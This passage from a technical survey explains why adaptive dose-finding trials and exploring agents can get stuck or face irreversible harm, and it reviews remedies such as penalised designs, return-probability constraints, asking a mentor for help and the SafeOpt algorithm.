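The slope $\beta$ is usually unknown, so one rule is to replace it with the best estimate from the data so far. Lai and Yuan recount that Anderson and Taylor studied such a rule in 1976, with fixed upper and lower limits on the input, and conjectured from simulations that it always converges to the right value. Lai and Robbins (1982), in *Iterated least squares in multiperiod control*, disproved this by showing that, with positive probability, the input goes to one of its limits and stays there forever.

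For example, suppose the permitted doses range from −1 to 1, the average response equals the dose, and the noise has a standard deviation of 1. The target response is 0, so the right dose is 0. The trial starts with one patient at each end of the range. By bad luck, the patient on the lowest dose has a response of 1.5 instead of −1, while the patient on the highest dose has the expected response of 1. The line through these two points slopes downwards and reaches the target at a dose of 5. The nearest permitted dose is 1, so the third patient gets that dose.

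That patient's response is again about 1, and so are the next patients' responses. The average at the highest dose settles near its true value, but nobody repeats the misleading measurement at the lowest dose, so the fitted line keeps its false downward slope. Every later patient gets the maximum dose, even though the responses are well above the target, because the fitted line implies that more of the drug would lower them.

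The trial stays stuck in this way only if its first measurement is wrong by more than two standard deviations in a particular direction, which happens about 2% of the time at each end. Lai and Robbins also found a remedy. If the slope estimate is kept within limits that contain the true value, the procedure does as well in the long run as if the slope were known. Doctors can usually rule out a downward slope for toxicity, so they can easily guard against this error.

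Learning can also stop away from the limits of the range. *On Incomplete Learning and Certainty-Equivalence Control* (Keskin and Zeevi, 2017) studies cases in which one action reveals nothing about the unknown quantity. Suppose doctors know the average response to a standard dose, but not how much the response changes when they depart from it. Giving the standard dose again cannot reveal that change. If their estimate happens to make a dose close to the standard one look best, the next results are almost pure noise and the estimate barely moves, so the doctors stay near the standard dose.

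In Keskin and Zeevi's simulations, the true sensitivity was 2.5, but about 20% of 2,000 runs settled on an estimate of 1 and were still there after 30,000 steps. At that estimate, their rule chose the uninformative action. This resembles turn-off in a cautious controller, except that this rule ignores uncertainty and acts on a wrong estimate. Keskin and Zeevi prove that discarding older results in a suitable way can prevent the problem without deliberate probing.

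### Simulated trials with good intentions

Fedorov and colleagues simulated trials of realistic and larger sizes to measure how often best-intention designs get stuck. In one task, the response follows a straight line and the goal is to find the dose that produces a target response, as in the example above. In the other, the response follows a quadratic curve that rises and then falls, and the goal is to find the dose at the peak. Doses ranged from −1 to 1, and the right dose was always 0. The team repeated both tasks with yes-or-no responses and simulated 10,000 trials for each case.

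The table gives the percentage of trials in which the estimate of the best dose was stuck at the highest or lowest dose after 100 patients and after 400. The last two columns give results for a design that favours informative doses but penalises harm.

| Response | Starting cohort | Best intention, 100 | Best intention, 400 | Penalised, 100 | Penalised, 400 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 2 | 1.9 | 1.8 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
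| Straight line | 8 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Quadratic | 3 | 11.3 | 10.9 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Quadratic | 12 | 1.8 | 1.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Yes/no, straight line | 4 | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.0 |
| Yes/no, straight line | 16 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Yes/no, quadratic | 6 | 6.5 | 5.8 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| Yes/no, quadratic | 24 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

Adding 300 patients hardly reduced the share of stuck trials, but a larger starting cohort, spread evenly over fixed doses, reduced it a lot. In the straight-line case, this is because starting with four patients at each end instead of one halves the noise in each average. The misleading result in the example would then require an error of four standard deviations, which almost never happens.

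The figures for the quadratic curve understate the problem because many trials also settled on wrong doses inside the range. With a starting cohort of three, the standard deviation of the final dose was 0.42 after 100 patients and 0.41 after 400. A starting cohort of 12 reduced these figures to 0.27 and 0.26, so enlarging the starting cohort helped far more than adding 300 patients later. In the straight-line case with a starting cohort of eight, by contrast, the standard deviation fell from 0.10 to 0.05, as expected with four times as much data. Fedorov and colleagues warn that a trial that settles on a wrong dose can give researchers unfounded confidence, because it looks the same as one that has found the right dose.

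Peaks are harder to find because the trial has to estimate how sharply the response curves, and doses near the peak say very little about that. The information about curvature depends on the fourth power of each dose's distance from the peak. If that distance shrinks as $1/\sqrt{n}$, the total information is proportional to

$$\sum_{n=1}^{\infty} \frac{1}{n^2} = \frac{\pi^2}{6} \approx 1.64,$$

so it stays finite however many patients enrol. For the slope of a straight line, the corresponding sum is $\sum 1/n$, which grows without limit, though only as slowly as $\ln n$. Fedorov and colleagues offer this as an explanation of their simulations, not a proof. It also suggests a remedy. If the trial adds random changes to the dose that shrink only as $n^{-1/4}$, their fourth powers add up to $\sum 1/n$ and learning continues.

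For yes-or-no responses, Fedorov and colleagues handled trials with too little data for a unique estimate by pulling the estimates slightly towards the true values, which no real trial could do. They report that this adjustment had a negligible effect after 20 to 30 patients.

### Charging for harm while seeking information

The penalised design in the table starts from D-optimality and subtracts a charge for harm. With a noise variance of 1, the next dose is the one that maximises

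$$\operatorname{Var}\big[\hat{y}(x)\big] - \frac{m\,\phi(x)}{\sum_{i=1}^{n}\phi(x_i)}, \qquad \phi(x) = (x - \hat{x}^*)^2 + c.$$

The first term is the uncertainty about the response at dose $x$. In the second term, $m$ is the number of unknown parameters, $\hat{x}^*$ is the current estimate of the best dose, and $c$ is a fixed penalty for each patient, which was 0.10 in the simulations. The goal is to gain the most information per unit of penalty.

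For a straight line, Fedorov and colleagues show that a design is optimal in this sense if its doses lie symmetrically around the right one and their average squared distance from it equals $c$. When $c$ is 0.10, for example, half the patients could get a dose 0.32 above the right one and the other half a dose 0.32 below it. Researchers can find this pattern only gradually, because it depends on the right dose, which they are still trying to find.

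If the cost of enrolling each patient, $c$, is zero, the best spread shrinks to zero and everyone gets the dose that looks right, as in a best-intention design. As $c$ rises, the doses should move further from the estimated best dose so that each patient provides more information. A sponsor who enters a high enrolment cost would therefore also be accepting more harm per patient, and whoever chooses $c$ needs to take that into account.

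A trial that seeks information can still get stuck. Fedorov and colleagues point out that for a straight-line model, a penalised c-optimal design, which seeks information only about the right dose, coincides with the best-intention rule. If the doses centre on the right one, spreading them out does not make the estimate of that dose more precise, so the criterion does not favour a spread. Yet without one, the trial may never reveal that its estimate of the slope is wrong. D-optimality avoids this because its criterion also includes information about the slope.

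### Who bears the risk

Fedorov and colleagues also compare the two approaches from the point of view of each party to a trial. The comparison below uses a straight-line model and compares a best-intention design, whose slope estimate stays within correct limits, with a D-optimal design without a penalty. Harm to a patient is the squared distance between the dose they get and the right dose. The expressions for the best-intention design are approximations for large trials.

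| Party | Risk | Best intention | D-optimal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future patients | Squared error of the final dose | $(\sigma/\beta)^2/N$ | $(\sigma/\beta)^2/N$ |
| All patients in the trial | Total harm | $(\sigma/\beta)^2 \ln N$ | $N$ |
| The $n$th patient | Harm to that patient | $(\sigma/\beta)^2/n$ | $1$ |
| Sponsor | Cost of starting and enrolling | $Q + qN$ | $Q + qN$ |

If $\sigma/\beta$ is 1 and the trial enrols 400 people, future patients face the same risk of 0.0025 under both designs. The total harm to trial participants is about 6 under the best-intention design and 400 under the D-optimal one. The harm to the hundredth patient is 0.01 and 1, respectively. By these measures, the best-intention design is clearly better, provided that nothing stops it from learning.

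Adding a cost of 0.10 per patient increases both totals by 40, to about 46 and 440. Fedorov and colleagues emphasise that both now grow in proportion to the number of patients, whereas one previously grew only logarithmically. But the gap between the totals stays the same, and so does the choice of which design is better for the patients. The cost would matter more in a comparison between designs that needed different numbers of patients. The paper's simulated totals do not settle how the cost affects the comparison, because the averages printed for 400 patients are as low as 4.2, although the cost per patient alone should contribute 40.

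A best-intention design provides little information about how the response changes around the chosen dose, which doctors may need if they later want to adjust it. In the straight-line model, when the doses centre on the right one, the sum of their squared distances from it measures both the harm to patients and the information about the slope. Over 400 patients, the penalised design with $c$ at 0.10 accumulates about 40 units of each, compared with about 6 for the best-intention design. No choice of doses can provide more information about the slope without the corresponding harm.

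Bartroff and Lai (2010), in *Approximate Dynamic Programming and Its Applications to the Design of Phase I*, combine the interests of present and future patients in a single quantity to minimise:

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{i=1}^{n} h(x_i, \eta) + g(\hat{\eta}, \eta)\Big].$$

Here $\eta$ is the right dose, $h$ is the harm to each trial participant from getting a different one, and $g$ is the loss from an error in the final estimate $\hat{\eta}$. Computing an exact solution is infeasible, so the method simulates the rest of the trial for each possible next dose, assuming that a simple clinical rule chooses all later doses. If the calculations were exact, the method would do at least as well overall as the simple rule. The resulting design sets the dose to a weighted average of one chosen for treatment and one chosen for learning. How much future patients count still depends on the size of $g$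 relative to $h$.

### A trial that settles on one dose cannot always find the right one

Most trials choose from a short list of doses instead of a continuous range. For this case, Azriel, Mandel and Rinott (2010), in *The Treatment Versus Experimentation Dilemma in Dose-finding Studies*, assume only that the probability of toxicity increases with the dose, and define the right dose as the one whose probability of toxicity is closest to a target. They prove that no design can guarantee, for every dose-toxicity curve that meets this assumption, that it will eventually give only the right dose. A trial that always gives the dose it currently estimates to be right is therefore not guaranteed to find it, even with unlimited patients, which means the estimate is not statistically *consistent*.

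The proof compares two curves that differ at a single dose. Suppose the target toxicity rate is 30%, and the first two doses have rates of 10% and 25%. The second dose is right if the third has a rate of 50%, but the third is right if its rate is 32%.

Suppose the design works when the third dose has the 50% rate. Then after some finite series of doses and results, it must have a positive chance of giving the second dose forever. The same series could occur if the third dose had the 32% rate, because every result in it would still be possible. If the design then gives only the second dose, whose toxicity rate is 25% in both cases, even results from a million more patients couldn't tell them apart. The design therefore has a positive chance of staying on the second dose when it should be using the third.

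A strong enough assumption about the curve removes the problem. If the assumed formula is correct and has only one unknown parameter, an accurate estimate of the toxicity rate at one dose gives the rates at all the others. Azriel and colleagues note that their argument still applies when the model has two or more unknown parameters.

A trial can also avoid the problem by continuing to use two doses. One design, adapted from an earlier method by Mukerjee, gives one patient in each pair the dose just below the estimated target and the other the dose just above it. Another chooses the dose that looks right with probability $1 - 1/k$ and its neighbour with probability $1/k$, where $k$ counts how often the trial has faced the same choice. The sum of $1/k$ is infinite, so the trial never stops checking the neighbouring dose, but the probability that a patient gets the right dose approaches 1.

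The theorem concerns what happens as the number of patients grows without limit. It does not show how likely a design is to get stuck, or which design is best for the 20 to 50 patients in a typical dose-finding trial. Azriel and colleagues compared six designs at these sizes, with 10,000 simulations per case, and none was best in every case. One was the continual reassessment method, a clinical rule that gives each patient the dose its model estimates to be right. With 50 patients, a target of 20% and a curve that rose slowly, it identified the right dose in 27% of trials, compared with 32% to 34% for the other designs. With a target of 30% and a steeper curve, it identified the right dose in 65% of trials, which was typical of the six designs, but it gave that dose to 51% of patients, compared with 37% to 46% under the others. A rule that is not guaranteed to find the right dose eventually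 may therefore still be better for the patients in a small trial.

Safety rules can also prevent the sampling that such guarantees require. Lee (2026), in *Learning the Maximum Tolerated Dose for Continuous Toxicity via Monotone Bayesian Trees*, proves that a flexible model will eventually identify the right dose if, among other conditions, the trial keeps sampling every part of the dose range. But Lee's simulated trials, of up to 45 patients, limit each dose increase and never lower the dose. As Lee acknowledges, the guarantee does not cover these trials, because they cannot return to a lower dose to learn more about it.

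## What changes when a mistake is irreversible

The dose-finding designs that avoid getting stuck never quite stop experimenting. This works as long as a bad result does limited harm and the trial can continue, but it may not work if one bad result can end the trial, use up the only sample or kill the patient whose treatment the agent manages.

### Why standard guarantees need second chances

Theorists usually judge a learning agent by its *regret*, the difference between the reward it collects and the reward the best policy would have collected. A typical guarantee is that regret grows more slowly than the number of steps, so the average loss per step shrinks towards zero. Most algorithms achieve this by trying every action often enough to find out how good it is. Suppose a bad action loses the agent at most 10 units of reward each time, and the agent needs 50 tries to learn to avoid it.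 The total loss is at most 500, which averages 5 per step over 100 steps but only 0.0005 per step over a million.

This argument fails if a single error can cause unlimited loss or lower every later reward. *Learning When Not to Learn* (Liaw and Plaut, 2025) describes how theorists exclude such errors by assumption. In problems where actions do not change the state, they assume that rewards are bounded. In other problems, they assume that the agent restarts at intervals or can get from any state to any other. *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (2019) notes that most methods with proven performance assume either that no mistake is fatal or that many fatal mistakes during training are acceptable. The second assumption is reasonable for training in a simulator but not in a hospital.

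One state is *reachable* from another if some policy leads to it from there. No good outcome is reachable from a trap, but whether a state is a trap can depend on who is available to help. In *When to Ask for Help*, Xie, Tajwar and colleagues (2022) trained agents to detect states that they could not leave by themselves, such as when a robot arm has pushed an object off a table. A person can put the object back, so this state is a trap only if the robot is unattended, whereas a patient's death is irreversible no matter who is available.

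*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim et al., 2025) uses an example called "Heaven or Hell" to show why traps make guarantees impossible without further assumptions. An agent has two actions. One leads to a reward of 1 at every later step, the other leads to 0 at every later step, and the agent cannot go back. If nothing distinguishes the actions beforehand, the agent can only guess. Any guarantee therefore requires another source of knowledge, such as a list of safe actions or someone to ask.

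### How small risks add up

If each probe has a separate probability $p$ of causing ruin, the probability of ruin within $n$ probes is

$$1-(1-p)^n.$$

If each probe has an independent 1% chance of causing irreversible harm, the chance that at least one of 100 probes does so is 63%. To keep this total risk below 5%, the agent would have to limit the risk of each probe to about 0.05%. If the risk per probe stays constant, the total approaches 100% as the number of probes grows. An agent can keep probing indefinitely without near-certain harm only if the risk per probe shrinks fast enough. For example, if the risk starts at 1% and halves with each probe, the total stays below 2%.

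The formula assumes that the risks are independent, and whether they are depends on where the 1% comes from. Suppose a chemist thinks there is a 1% chance that a certain mixture always explodes, and otherwise it never does. If the first run is uneventful, the other 99 are safe, so the total risk is 1%. If the explosion instead depends on a fault that occurs at random in one run out of 100, the total risk is 63%. An agent that records only "1% risk" for each run cannot tell these cases apart, so limiting the risk of each action does not by itself limit the risk of a whole campaign.

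### What a dangerous test is worth

Suppose an agent can commit to a new process that pays +10 with probability 0.6 and −8 otherwise, and it cannot undo the commitment. Committing now is worth

$$0.6 \times 10 - 0.4 \times 8 = 2.8$$

on average. A perfect test that costs 1 would let the agent commit only in the good case and otherwise do nothing. This is worth $0.6 \times 10 - 1 = 5$, so the test adds 2.2.

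Now suppose the test has a probability $q$ of causing a loss of 50 that ends the matter, leaving the agent unable to commit afterwards. The agent pays for the test either way, so testing is worth

$$-1 + (1-q)\times 6 - 50q = 5 - 56q.$$

This is better than committing immediately only if $q$ is below $2.2/56$, or about 3.9%.

An agent that counted the 50 but forgot that the disaster also prevents any later action would accept a risk of up to 4.4%. The difference is small because the disaster destroys only one opportunity, worth 6. If it also prevented 20 later decisions worth 5 each, the limit would fall to about 1.4%. In the earlier blood-pressure example, a longer future always favoured probing, because more decisions could use the result. When a probe can be fatal, a longer future also gives the agent more to lose. Which effect is larger depends on how many of the later decisions the result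 would improve.

The economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher made a related argument in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974). A developer cannot restore a wild valley after building on it, but can wait and build later. If better information about the valley's value will be available later, building now should require more than a positive expected benefit, even for a developer who is indifferent to risk. Arrow and Fisher called the benefit of keeping the choice open *quasi-option value*.

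In the example above, if the agent could wait and learn without loss whether the process was good, waiting would be worth 6, which is 3.2 more than committing now. If it could also undo a bad commitment for a total loss of 1, committing now would be worth 5.6, and waiting would add only 0.4. Most of the benefit of waiting therefore comes from the commitment being permanent.

Arrow and Fisher's argument for waiting concerns a developer who learns more by doing so. A doctor who postpones the first human dose learns nothing about it unless someone else supplies the evidence. The argument is therefore a good reason to use other sources of information first, such as animal studies or another laboratory's results, but it gives much less reason to wait when the information can come only from the probe.

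### Requiring a way back

Moldovan and Abbeel (2012), in *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes*, turned the idea of keeping options open into a condition on an exploring agent. If someone interrupts the exploration, the agent must be able to get home with at least a chosen probability $\delta$. Formally,

$$\mathbb{E}_{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}^{P}_{s_0,\pi_o}\Big[\mathbb{E}^{P}_{S_T,\pi_r}[B_{s_0}]\Big] \ge \delta.$$

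The agent leaves its home state $s_0$ under an exploring policy $\pi_o$. At a random time $T$, it receives a recall signal in state $S_T$ and switches to a return policy $\pi_r$. $B_{s_0}$ is 1 if the agent gets home and 0 otherwise. The outermost average is over possible values of $P$, which describes how the world works, weighted by the belief $\beta$.

Moldovan and Abbeel show why three simpler conditions fail. The first restricts the agent to a list of safe states and actions. This fails because the same action can belong to both a safe plan and an unsafe one, and the danger may depend on how often the agent repeats it. For example, taking a blood sample is harmless once but not fifty times in a day.

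The second is to require only that a way back exists. If there are two doors and the agent does not know which one leads home, a way back exists, but the agent may take the wrong door and never return. The condition above therefore requires a single return policy that works across the possible worlds.

The third is to check safety in an average of the possible worlds. Suppose a drug has a dangerous effect, and an antidote works every time in half of all patients and never in the others. In the average model, each dose of antidote has a 50% chance of working, so ten doses would almost certainly save the patient. In reality, the patient's chance of being saved is 50% however many doses the doctor gives.

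*Contingency Planning with Latent World Models under Irreversible Outcomes* (2026) proves a similar result for planners that predict only the average outcome of an action. Suppose a crossing takes 20 steps and a detour takes 24. The crossing is safe in one environment, but in another it has a 10% chance of leaving the agent stuck for the rest of a 100-step episode. The crossing is therefore 4 steps faster than the detour in the first environment and 4 steps slower, on average, in the second. The theorem shows that the planner's average predictions can be identical in both environments. When they are, the planner takes the same route in both and loses time in at least one.

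Deciding whether any policy meets Moldovan and Abbeel's condition is NP-hard in general, so no known method is guaranteed to solve large cases efficiently. They therefore use a stricter condition that the agent can check by solving two ordinary planning problems. The agent may reject some safe plans, but under its belief it never accepts one that breaks the original condition.

The method was tested on a simulated rover exploring a 2-by-1-kilometre area of Mars. The rover could descend slopes of up to 45 degrees but climb only 5 degrees, so it could easily enter a crater it couldn't leave. The table shows how much each version reduced uncertainty about the terrain in 15,000 steps.

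| Required probability of return | Reduction in uncertainty (entropy) |
|---|---|
| 98% | 7,680 |
| 90% | 12,660 |
| 70% | 35,975 |
| No requirement | 3,214 |

The rover with no return requirement soon got stuck in a crater and learned least. Even with a required return probability of 98%, the rover learned more than twice as much, so here the safety condition helped exploration. But lowering that probability to 70% increased the information almost fivefold, and a rover that had to be certain of returning could not explore at all. These results come from single simulated runs on one map.

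The 2% risk allowance also applies to each plan separately. The algorithm plans again after every step and treats its current position as the new home. If ten successive plans each used their full allowance, the agent would have an 18% chance of getting stuck. To cap the total risk, the algorithm would have to carry a single allowance over from one plan to the next.

Taking safe steps and keeping a way back are separate requirements for an agent, and meeting one does not ensure the other. In *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* (2016), a simulated rover explored without considering whether it could return, and it soon reached a place with no safe path to its next target.

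### An agent that must try everything

Some theorists set a more modest goal than low regret. They want the agent to eventually do as well as possible from whatever situation it is in. *Asymptotically Optimal Agents* (2011) proposed two versions of this goal. A *strongly* asymptotically optimal agent approaches the best possible performance in every environment in a given class. A *weakly* asymptotically optimal agent needs to do so only on average over time, so it may explore for ever with decreasing frequency. In *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments*, Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2019) constructed an agent that meets the strong standard in every environment whose probabilities a computer program could calculate, provided the agent looks only a limited distance ahead.

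An agent in a trap can still be asymptotically optimal, because no policy could do better from there. But Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) show in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* that even this forgiving goal is dangerous. They prove that, with probability 1, a strongly asymptotically optimal agent will either cause any given event or lose the recurring opportunity to cause it. If the event is the agent's own destruction, the agent ends up either destroyed or "incapacitated", meaning so limited that it can no longer destroy itself. They prove a slightly weaker result for weakly asymptotically optimal agents.

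The proof starts from an agent that tries a course of action some number of times and then gives up on it for good. Some computable environment matches everything the agent has seen but would give the maximum reward forever after one more try. An agent that has to do well in every computable environment must therefore try again, and the same reasoning applies after every failure. If each try has at least a probability $\varepsilon$ of destroying the agent, the chance of surviving $n$ tries is at most $(1-\varepsilon)^n$, which falls to zero as $n$ grows.

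The theorem assumes that the real environment offers no way to get nearly maximal reward forever, since an agent that had found one could safely stop exploring. Cohen and colleagues add that the conclusion holds for known asymptotically optimal agents even without this assumption. The theorem also assumes that the agent cannot rule out any computable environment in advance. This second assumption fails for a laboratory agent whose designers have told it that certain mixtures explode and that no reward follows the explosion.

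The result also gives no timescale. Suppose an agent repeats a dangerous experiment with probability $1/k$ at its $k$th opportunity, and each repetition has a 1% chance of destroying it. The agent is certain to be destroyed eventually because the sum of $1/k$ is infinite, but it has only about a 13% chance of being destroyed within the first million opportunities. For a trial with 50 patients, the theorem is mainly a reason not to require that an agent always learn the truth in the end.

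An agent that maximises expected reward under its belief need not meet that demand. In an example from Cohen and colleagues, one action always gives a reward of 0.5. The other either gives 0 until an unknown time and 1 afterwards, or gives 0 for ever. Trying the uncertain action once at the start raises the agent's expected value from 0.5 to about 0.59. After a failed attempt at step 100, the agent is 99% sure that the action will never give a reward, and another attempt would be worth at most 0.46. The agent therefore stops trying it and may never get the higher reward. The best-intention designs have the same weakness, but Cohen and colleagues consider stopping reasonable where exploration can be fatal.

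### Learning by asking for help

Another solution is to let someone else explore. Cohen and colleagues designed an agent called Mentee that explores only by handing control to a mentor, and does so more often when it expects to learn more. They proved that the probability of handing over control falls to zero and that, in the long run, the agent earns at least as much reward as the mentor. They tested it on a grid of 100 squares, each with a 20% chance of containing a trap. The mentor knew where the traps were but otherwise moved at random. Mentee handed over control on about 7% of steps and outperformed both the mentor and three agents that explored by themselves.

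In Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, the agent either acts or asks a mentor at each step. The mentor shows what they would do in the present case, and gives no score or estimate of the danger. The agent never learns how close it came to disaster, because in real life people observe whether a catastrophe happened and not how probable it was. If $\mu_t$ is the probability of avoiding catastrophe at step $t$, given that none has occurred, the probability of avoiding it throughout is the product

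$$\prod_{t=1}^{T}\mu_t.$$

Regret is the mentor's value of this product minus the agent's. The total regret has to go to zero, because many tiny risks can still make the product small even when the average loss shrinks towards zero.

Their first result is that if the agent asks for help on a vanishing share of steps, there are problems in which the mentor is sure to avoid catastrophe and the agent is almost sure to cause one. The proof divides the possible cases into many small sections, where knowing the right action in one section doesn't help the agent choose in the others. An agent that rarely asks gets no advice in most sections, so it has to guess there. Each wrong guess adds only a little risk, but the agent makes so many that its overall chance of avoiding catastrophe approaches zero.

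To rule this out, Plaut, Zhu and Russell assume that the mentor's policy belongs to a known class that is simple enough to learn. They also assume that advice carries over to similar cases:

$$\big|\mu_t(s,\pi^m(s)) - \mu_t(s,\pi^m(s'))\big| \le L\,\lVert s-s'\rVert.$$

Here $\pi^m(s)$ is what the mentor would do in case $s$, and $L$ is a constant. In case $s$, following the mentor's advice for a different case $s'$ raises the risk by at most $L$ times the distance between the two cases. For instance, a doctor's advice about a 3-millimetre spot on an X-ray probably also applies to a similar spot of 3.1 millimetres.

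The agent first uses an ordinary learning method to propose an action, then looks for the most similar earlier case in which the mentor recommended that action. If the case is similar enough, the agent follows the proposal. Otherwise, it asks the mentor. It also sometimes asks at random to keep the learning method accurate. The learning method limits how often the agent disagrees with the mentor, and the similarity check limits how dangerous each disagreement can be. Under these assumptions, both the total regret and the share of steps on which the agent asks go to zero as the number of steps grows.

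In their later work, Plaut and colleagues extended this to agents that must also earn reward in environments with traps and no restarts. Over $T$ steps, both the lost reward and the number of questions grow roughly in proportion to

$$T^{(2n+1)/(2n+2)},$$

where $n$ is the number of features that describe a case. Ignoring constants and logarithms, an agent facing a million steps would ask on about 3% of them if one feature were enough, but on about 53% if it needed ten. A patient's record has far more than ten features. The theorem shows that safe learning is possible in principle, but as it stands it would save a hospital very little supervision.

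### When the mentor is wrong, slow or absent

These guarantees compare the agent with its mentor, so an agent that copies a careless doctor well will be about as dangerous as the doctor. Plaut, Zhu and Russell suggest that it may be better to avoid an application if no mentor for it is almost always safe. Cohen and colleagues add that a mentor may avoid a dangerous series of actions only because it is complicated and unfamiliar, and may not recognise the danger if the agent proposes it. In some cases, it is therefore safer to ask the mentor what they would do than to ask them to approve the agent's idea.

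The theory also assumes that the answer arrives before the agent has to act. In *AI Safety via Generalization and Caution*, Plaut recommends doing nothing or following a cautious fallback policy until help comes. A robot arm can usually stop and wait, but an agent that controls a patient's ventilator cannot. Its designers would need a fallback that keeps the patient stable for as long as a doctor might take to respond.

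Asking for help at the right time is also hard. The proofs require a perfect measure of how similar two cases are, which no one has. Plaut describes tests in a video game where agents had learned to run to the right-hand wall, although the real goal was to get a coin. Two established methods for detecting unfamiliar situations did no better than asking at random. The best methods were only moderately successful, and one of them worked partly because pursuing the wrong goal did no harm in the game.

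An agent without a mentor can decline to act. Plaut reports an experiment in which 12 language models carried out 144 tasks with simulated tools. Detailed instructions on when to quit raised the average safety score by 0.40 on a scale from 0 to 3 and lowered the helpfulness score by only 0.03. The experiment did not test a prompt that mentioned safety without offering the option to quit, so quitting may not have caused the improvement.

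### The cost of refusing to explore

Liaw and Plaut study an agent that can either act or abstain, and learns nothing when it abstains. They prove that recklessness and excessive caution can both fail. If very unfamiliar cases are common enough, an agent that always acts the first time can have an infinite expected loss. But if every case is far from anything familiar, acting might always be beneficial or always be disastrous, and the agent cannot find out which without risking disaster. No algorithm can then guarantee that its average loss will shrink to zero. Their own algorithm acts only in a region around familiar cases, and stops acting in any part of that region where there is evidence that acting is harmful.

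In their model, abstaining always has a value of exactly 0. This is reasonable for a robot that can leave a flask on the shelf, but a patient with a progressing disease gets worse while the doctor abstains. To see how much this matters, suppose that in the earlier example doing nothing has a value of −5 instead of 0, and that the loss of 50 already includes whatever follows a disastrous test. The table gives the highest probability of disaster at which the test is still worth running.

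| Value of doing nothing | Value of a safe test | Limit if the agent may commit untested | Limit if it may not |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 3.9% | 8.9% |
| −5 | 3 | 0.4% | 14.8% |

When the agent may commit without testing, a harmful fallback makes the test less useful, because falling back after a bad result still causes harm. Drug regulators generally do not allow untested treatments into ordinary use, so the last column is closer to their situation. In that column, the harm of doing nothing raises the acceptable risk of the test from 8.9% to 14.8%.

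The numbers can be much more lopsided in medicine. Suppose a disease kills 1,000 people a year, and a new drug has an even chance of preventing a fifth of those deaths. Each year of delay then leads to 100 more deaths on average. A first trial in 30 patients, each with a 2% risk of fatal toxicity, would cause 0.6 deaths on average. Even if the drug had only a 1 in 50 chance of working, a year's delay would lead to 4 more deaths on average. The trial can still be run after a year's wait, but the deaths in the meantime are irreversible. An agent that counts only the harm its own actions cause would ignore these deaths.

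The comparison does not settle how much some patients may risk for others, and it leaves out what happens to later patients if the trial goes badly. Deaths among the first few participants could lead a regulator or the developer to abandon a drug that would have worked at a lower dose. Future patients therefore also have an interest in a cautious first trial, as long as the caution does not prevent it from starting.

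## Algorithms that explore only where safety can be checked

An agent that explores cautiously needs a rule for which probes to allow. Its designers can subtract a penalty for risk from the value of each action, or forbid every action whose risk exceeds a fixed limit. They can also set an *exploration budget*, a limit on the total cost or risk the agent may incur while learning.

### Penalties, limits and budgets

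Suppose a laboratory agent is considering three experiments that could each cause an explosion. It estimates the gain from each in arbitrary units and subtracts 1,000 times the probability of an explosion.

| Experiment | Expected gain | Risk of explosion | Penalty | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 0.05% | 0.5 | 4.5 |
| B | 15 | 2% | 20 | −5 |
| C | 60 | 5% | 50 | 10 |

The agent rejects B and runs C, although C is more than twice as likely to cause an explosion. Doubling the penalty would stop it from running C, but it would still run an equally dangerous experiment with an expected gain above 100.

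A hard limit of 0.1% on the risk of each experiment rules out B and C, however much the agent expects to gain from them. But it doesn't stop the agent from repeating A, and 100 repetitions with independent risks carry a 4.9% chance of an explosion. A risk budget of 1% for the whole campaign would allow about 20 repetitions of A, but it would also let the agent use it all on a single experiment with a 1% risk. A designer can prevent both problems by combining the limit with the budget.

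All of these rules depend on knowing the risks. If the true risk of A is 5%, the hard limit allows the kind of experiment it was meant to prevent. Most research on safe exploration therefore studies how an agent can establish that an action is safe before taking it.

### How SafeOpt works

SafeOpt, which Sui and colleagues introduced in 2015, searches for the best setting of a process while trying never to use an unsafe one. Engineers and researchers have applied it and its variants to industrial controllers, robots and deep brain stimulation.

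Suppose an agent controls the stirring speed in a tank of growing cells. The cells run out of oxygen if it stirs too slowly, and the blades tear them apart if it stirs too fast. A score measures how well the cells grow. If the true score falls below 20, the culture dies, and the laboratory cannot replace it. The researchers know that 100 revolutions per minute (rpm) is safe. Without this *known safe starting point*, the agent could not justify even its first experiment.

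SafeOpt then needs a model that can predict the score at untried speeds. It uses a *Gaussian process*, a probability distribution over whole curves, which here are the possible relationships between speed and growth. A function called the *kernel* sets how strongly the scores at two speeds are related, and the relation usually weakens as the speeds get further apart. After one measurement $y_1$ at speed $x_1$, the predicted score at speed $x$ has mean and variance

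$$\mu(x) = m + \frac{k(x,x_1)}{k(x_1,x_1)+v}\,(y_1-m), \qquad \sigma^2(x) = k(x,x) - \frac{k(x,x_1)^2}{k(x_1,x_1)+v}.$$

Here $m$ is the model's predicted score before any measurement, $k$ is the kernel, and $v$ is the variance of the measurement noise. With more measurements, the same calculation uses matrices.

Suppose the model initially predicts a score of 40 at every speed, with a standard deviation of 20, and the noise has a standard deviation of 3. The correlation between scores is 0.61 for speeds 30 rpm apart and 0.14 for speeds 60 rpm apart. The first run, at 100 rpm, gives a score of 50.

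| Speed | Predicted score | Standard deviation | Lower bound | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 rpm | 50 | 3 | 44 | 56 |
| 130 rpm | 46 | 16 | 14 | 78 |
| 160 rpm | 41 | 20 | 1 | 81 |

The *confidence bounds* in the last two columns are $\ell_t(x) = \mu_t(x) - \beta_t\sigma_t(x)$ and $u_t(x) = \mu_t(x) + \beta_t\sigma_t(x)$, where $t$ is the step number and $\beta_t = 2$.

The original version of SafeOpt also assumes a known limit $L$ on how steeply the score can change with speed. Mathematicians call this a Lipschitz constant. From the bounds and this limit, the algorithm works out the *safe set*:

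$$S_t = \bigcup_{x \in S_{t-1}} \{\, x' : \ell_t(x) - L\,d(x,x') \ge h \,\}.$$

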